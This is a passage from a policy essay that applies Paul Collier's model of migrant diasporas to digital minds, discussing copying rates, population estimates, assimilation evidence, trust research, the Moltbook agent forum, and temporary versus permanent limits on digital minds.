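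Collier tested part of this after the book came out. In *Migration, Diasporas and Culture*, Collier and Hoeffler (2018) studied migration from 101 poorer countries to 20 rich ones between 1960 and 2000. An extra 1,000 immigrants from a country was associated with about 749 more arrivals from it over the next decade. That is an attraction of between 6% and 7.5% a year, depending on how the ten-year figure is converted, although their figures include everybody born in the country of origin, including people like the cricketer.

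Collier and Hoeffler had no direct measure of absorption, so they inferred it from the finding that earlier immigrants attracted more newcomers when the two countries were culturally further apart. This would make sense if those immigrants had kept closer ties with home. But the measure of cultural distance was genetic distance, which is roughly how long ago two populations separated. Greater distance between languages, by contrast, reduced migration and did not clearly change how strongly earlier immigrants attracted newcomers. Language is one of the more obvious parts of a culture, so this casts doubt on the genetic measure, and Collier and Hoeffler ask for more research on it. The genetic measure also could not be applied to digital minds, because they have no genes.

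Caplan accepts that diasporas attract migrants but draws the opposite conclusion, that open borders would be less disruptive than people fear. If migration starts small and builds up over decades, businesses have time to prepare for the new workers and customers. This is reasonable for migrants from Sudan, his example, but it depends on each wave needing time to write home, save up and travel, and software has no such delays.

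### Newcomers who can copy themselves

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the population of digital minds could change as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population would in several centuries. Copying software is quick and exact, and firms could keep building hardware for as long as the copies' work paid for it.

If a population of digital minds doubles every six months, it grows by about 12% a month, and a thousand minds become a billion in ten years. If every new mind started outside the wider society, that society would have to absorb more than 12% of the separate community each month to stop it from growing. Half of any group of newcomers would have to be absorbed in less than six months, and so would half of the next group, which would be twice as large.

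But a copy of an integrated mind is already integrated. If an assistant has worked for ten years at a clinic in Akureyri, in northern Iceland, and the health service makes a hundred copies of it for other clinics, each copy will speak the Icelandic that the original learned from patients, get the local jokes and know not to phone anyone during a big handball match. The copies wouldn't join a diaspora, so their number could double every month without enlarging one. Collier's model assumes that newcomers bring a different culture with them, and these copies don't. Copies of a mind that knows nothing about Iceland would enlarge the diaspora, so a government worried about absorption should pay attention to which minds people copy.

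The copies would still have one difficulty that the original did not. Belonging to a town involves knowing people and being known by them, and copying the assistant would reproduce only its knowledge of them. If a patient had confided in the assistant about her divorce, for example, a hundred copies would remember it, but they would be strangers to her.

Humans can also keep up only a limited number of relationships. Collier and Hoeffler mention the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's hypothesis that this number is about the same in every society. Suppose each of Iceland's roughly 400,000 people can have ten digital friends, and a digital mind needs twenty human friends to live mainly among humans. Then at most 200,000 digital minds could live that way at once, however slowly they arrived.

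That would be a reason to limit the total number of digital minds, not just the rate at which they arrive. There is no real equivalent in human immigration, because immigrants who settle in can help later arrivals do the same, so the society's capacity to absorb newcomers grows with its population. The same would be true of digital minds if those already integrated could help others settle. Anyone who thinks that only human friends count has to explain why a human immigrant's friendship can draw a newcomer into Icelandic life but a digital mind's can't.

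### How many there might be, and how soon

The six-month doubling time is invented, but Shiller's estimates, published in January 2026, imply growth almost that fast for a few years. He uses two methods. In the first, he lists possible uses for digital minds, such as virtual friends, secretaries, robot pets and office workers, and guesses how many people will adopt each one and when. In the second, he projects the world's supply of AI chips, assumes that a small share of it will run digital minds, and calculates how many minds that share could support.

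His median estimate by the first method is about 4.8 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 561 million in 2040. If these medians are treated as a single path, the population doubles about every ten and a half months between 2030 and 2035, then grows by an average of about 17% a year until 2040. The upper end of his range is 2.3 billion in 2030 and 20 billion in 2035. The second method gives 44 million in 2030 if digital minds get a ten-thousandth of the computing capacity, and 508 million if they get ten times that share and the capacity grows faster.

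Shiller's estimates for the same year have a median of 4.8 million and an upper end of 2.3 billion, which is too wide a range to plan around one number. He expects chips to be plentiful, so he thinks the total depends mainly on what people want. They may enjoy machines with personalities, or they may find them distasteful, in which case firms will make their products blander. Office work may go to person-like systems or to specialised tools that nobody would mistake for minds. The total also depends on the incomes of the world's middle classes, who would be the main customers. Shiller's figures leave open how many digital minds would have experiences.

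For Collier's model, the minds' activities matter more than their total number. At the median, most would be companions, secretaries and game characters. Shiller guesses that a virtual friend would be active for about six hours a week, because it has no obvious reason to run when its human is busy. Such a mind could hardly belong to a diaspora, since it would spend nearly all its active time with a member of the host society.

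Shiller's averages differ because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers of digital office workers and simulation participants. The number of these minds would not depend on how many humans wanted company, and they might deal almost entirely with one another. Separate communities therefore seem most likely in the scenarios with the most digital minds. A rule to prevent such communities could focus on large all-digital workforces and exempt companions.

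### How quickly human immigrants settle in

Collier's worry about human immigration depends on absorption being slow. Absorption is slow for individuals, but it usually happens over generations. The economists Ran Abramitzky, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson, in *Do Immigrants Assimilate More Slowly Today Than in the Past?* (2020), studied the names that immigrants to the United States gave their children. After 20 years in the country, immigrants had closed about half the gap between their choices and those of the native-born. The pace was similar in the early twentieth century and in recent decades.

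If half of a diaspora left it every 20 years, a would be about 3.4% a year. This is only a rough guide, because an average can move halfway without half the people leaving. It is also lower than the attraction Collier and Hoeffler found, which suggests that diasporas should hardly ever stabilize, but many have. Britain has a large Irish diaspora, and Irish people have been free to live there since Ireland became independent, but migration rose and fell with the two economies and most of the Irish stayed at home. The attraction evidently weakens when people have less to gain by moving, which the equation leaves out by treating m as constant.

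Immigrant families usually lose their original language within a few generations. The sociologists Rubén Rumbaut, Douglas Massey and Frank Bean reported in 2006 that even Mexican families in Southern California kept the ability to speak Spanish well for only about three generations. These families lived near the border and among millions of other Spanish speakers, where Collier's model would predict slow absorption.

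The Amish are an exception. These Protestant farming communities have spoken a German dialect in the United States since the eighteenth century. They have large families and most of their children stay, so their population doubles about every 20 years and has grown from roughly 5,000 in 1900 to 400,000. By Collier's reasoning they should worry Americans, but few seem to be worried. Only about one American in 850 is Amish, and the Amish mostly want their neighbours to leave them alone. A separate community that keeps growing may do no harm for a very long time.

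*Migration and Cultural Change* uses surveys of values from many pairs of countries between 1981 and 2014. Migration made the countries more alike, but mainly because migrants passed on the host country's values to people in their home countries. The evidence did not fit the idea that immigrants threaten the host country's culture.

Digital minds might not follow the human pattern. The absorption of human immigrants relies heavily on their children, who go to school with local children and often answer their parents in the new language. A digital mind may have no children, and its copies keep its character. Its makers could provide a substitute by training each new edition partly on what earlier editions had learned in the country. New editions might appear every few months, so the equivalent of three generations could pass in a year or two.

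Collier wants governments to speed up absorption. His proposals, quoted in Open Borders' review *Paul Collier’s Exodus and the risks of migrant diasporas*, are to crack down on discrimination, spread immigrants across the country, limit the share of diaspora children in each school, and pay for language lessons while requiring immigrants to learn the language. The reviewer objects that some of this is coercive. Dispersal can also deprive people of useful help. The economists Per-Anders Edin, Peter Fredriksson and Olof Åslund found in 2003 that low-skilled refugees in Sweden earned more if the authorities had placed them near more of their compatriots. Dispersal might harm digital minds less, because a digital accountant who worked in a human team could still call a digital friend at any time.

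### Diversity and trust

Collier thinks a large separate community matters because it weakens trust, and Miller's case also relies partly on trust. LSE's *exodus immigration and multiculturalism in the 21st century* (2014) reports his view that diversity brings new ideas but too much of it weakens cooperation, so some intermediate amount is best. The World Bank's *Collier’s Exodus*, a review that calls his recommendations reckless, describes his claim that beyond some point diasporas undermine trust among the natives themselves. Collier links this loss of trust to a retreat from redistribution. Rohac replied that government spending was a larger share of the American economy than in the 1970s, and about the same share of the British economy as in 1979.

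Ethnic diversity seems to go with lower trust, but the link is very weak. *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust* (2020), by Peter Dinesen, Merlin Schaeffer and Kim Sønderskov, combined 1,001 estimates from 87 studies and found an average correlation of about −0.03, which accounts for less than a thousandth of the variation in trust. The link was stronger for trust in neighbours and when researchers measured diversity within a small area. This average does not rule out a sharp fall in trust at very high levels of diversity, but a claim that such a threshold exists needs other evidence.

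Later work suggests that the kind of contact matters. In an experiment published in 2020, the political scientist Salma Mousa worked with Christian footballers in northern Iraq whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. She assigned some to all-Christian teams and others to teams with a few Muslim players. Christians in the mixed teams became friendlier towards Muslim players and were more likely to be training with Muslims six months later. They were not clearly more willing to mix with Muslim strangers in other settings. Playing together seems to have built trust within a few months among people who knew each other.

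Mixed workplaces might do the same for humans and digital minds, but nobody has shown this. All this research concerns trust between humans. Digital minds might also damage trust in a way that immigrants don't, if people could no longer tell whether a stranger online was human. Admitting them more slowly would do little to prevent this.

### What a separate community of digital minds would look like

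Moltbook, an online discussion forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. AI agents are programs that can browse, write and carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. More than 150,000 of them registered within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete and founded Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans. A separate digital society seemed to have formed in less than a week.

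People were directing much of the activity on Moltbook. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have, an average of 88 each. Li used the timing of posts to judge which agents were acting on their own. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically of four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly. A person can tell an agent to post at any time, which can make its posts irregular. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts to judge, 15.3% were regular, 54.8% were irregular and the rest fell in between. None of the six episodes that attracted the most attention clearly began with a regular account. Four accounts, apparently under common control, wrote 32% of all the comments.

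Timing is imperfect evidence of human involvement, because technical faults can also make an agent post irregularly, and Li's other signs, such as promotional language, did not match the timing. The best support for using timing comes from a security breach that closed the site for about 44 hours. Every agent then needed new login details, and most of those that returned first had posted irregularly, as expected if people were actively running them. Even an agent that posted regularly may have had little independence. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that the owner's configuration files determine what an agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it discusses. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) reports that its busiest account posted 6,384 times in 15 days, but it did not verify that all the accounts were non-human.

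The agents also formed few lasting relationships. Li found that nearly 94% of comments answered a post directly instead of continuing a conversation, and that agents returned each other's attention far less often than people do on human networks. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that no agent stayed influential and that the population reached no stable consensus, which it attributes to the lack of a shared social memory. Activity soon began to decline slowly, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026). *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), a study of the first three and a half days, notes that agents often used the phrase "my human". It leaves open whether they were imitating human social life or had a different kind of social life.

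Moltbook was therefore not much like a diaspora, although its agents talked to each other all day. The nurse in Leeds chooses her Somali friends, remembers what they did for her, and might teach a new arrival how the community celebrates Eid. To form a separate community, digital minds would similarly have to prefer each other's company when they had alternatives, and newcomers would have to pick up customs that outlasted any one member. Ten thousand agents that exchange invoices in an office would not qualify, even if they never spoke to a human. Later agents might qualify, since designers can add a shared memory.

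### Limiting the rate or the total

Speed can justify a temporary limit on how many new digital minds arrive each year if most of them come as strangers and would otherwise form separate communities faster than they settled in. It doesn't justify limiting copies of minds that are already at home in the country, and it gives very little support to a permanent cap on the total. Suppose Denmark admitted 100,000 digital minds a year and each took ten years to settle in. After sixty years there would be six million of them, about as many as there are Danes today, but only a million would still be living apart. Speed would be no reason to object to the other five million, because they would already have settled in.

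The limit would have to be a fixed number rather than a percentage, because percentage growth compounds. A population of one million that grows by 10% a year reaches 2.6 million after ten years and 117 million after fifty.

A temporary limit also achieves little unless absorption improves while it is in force. If a country in the second row of the table stopped all arrivals for ten years and then went back to its old rules, growth would resume. The government would have to use the ten years to improve absorption, for example by placing digital minds in mixed teams and measuring how quickly they made friends outside their own group. Shiller's medians suggest the fastest growth might last only until the mid-2030s, but his range is too wide to choose an end date for the limit now.

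*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) discusses the strain that copying digital minds would put on welfare budgets and elections. This strain would continue after newcomers settled in, because even a fully integrated digital mind would still draw benefits and vote. It might therefore justify permanent rules on copying, but cultural preservation would not be the reason for them.

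Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the will to reverse them. A permanent cap on the number of digital minds could easily be such a choice, because the minds it prevented would never exist to argue for its repeal.

Temporary limits also tend to outlast their original terms. Congress first excluded Chinese labourers for ten years, but the exclusion lasted 61. Besides setting an expiry date, a parliament could specify in advance what evidence would end its limit. For instance, it might lift the limit once most digital minds that had been in the country for two years spent at least half their social time with people outside their own group. Digital companions that met this test from their first day would not need a limit.
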